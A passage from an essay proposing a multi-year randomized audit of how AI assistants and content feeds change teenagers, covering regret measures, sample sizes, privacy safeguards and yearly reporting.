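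**Later regret** is the hardest to measure. As in the guitar example, a girl who has come to love clips may sincerely regret nothing, so researchers should ask her at 13 which changes she would welcome and which she would hate, then compare those answers with the ones she gives at 15 and 18. They could also ask again after she has spent a month without the product and seen a summary of what it showed her and what the company was trying to increase. If she still approves of how she has changed, that is better evidence that the change was good for her, though she could be glad of a change that narrowed her life.

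These measures can show that a product caused a change only if some teenagers use a different version. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to an assistant with or without an easy route to finished answers, or to a feed that gives more or less weight to topics the volunteers choose. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, they would need about 1,600 people in each group at the end. If half dropped out over five years, they would have to start with 3,200 in each. That would be a large study for a university but a small one for OpenAI, which says ChatGPT has more than a billion users a week.

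Such an audit would also be intrusive, because it would record what a teenager likes, who she talks to and what she regrets. An independent body should hold the data and publish only group results. She should be able to leave the audit without losing access to the product, and to decide again at 18 whether researchers may keep her records.

Five years is a long time for an AI product, and OpenAI will probably replace its models several times before the first participants turn 18. The auditors should therefore compare design choices that are likely to outlast a single model, such as whether an assistant remembers earlier chats by default. They should also publish results every year, so that if a version weakens 14-year-olds' writing, the company can fix it while those students are still at school.
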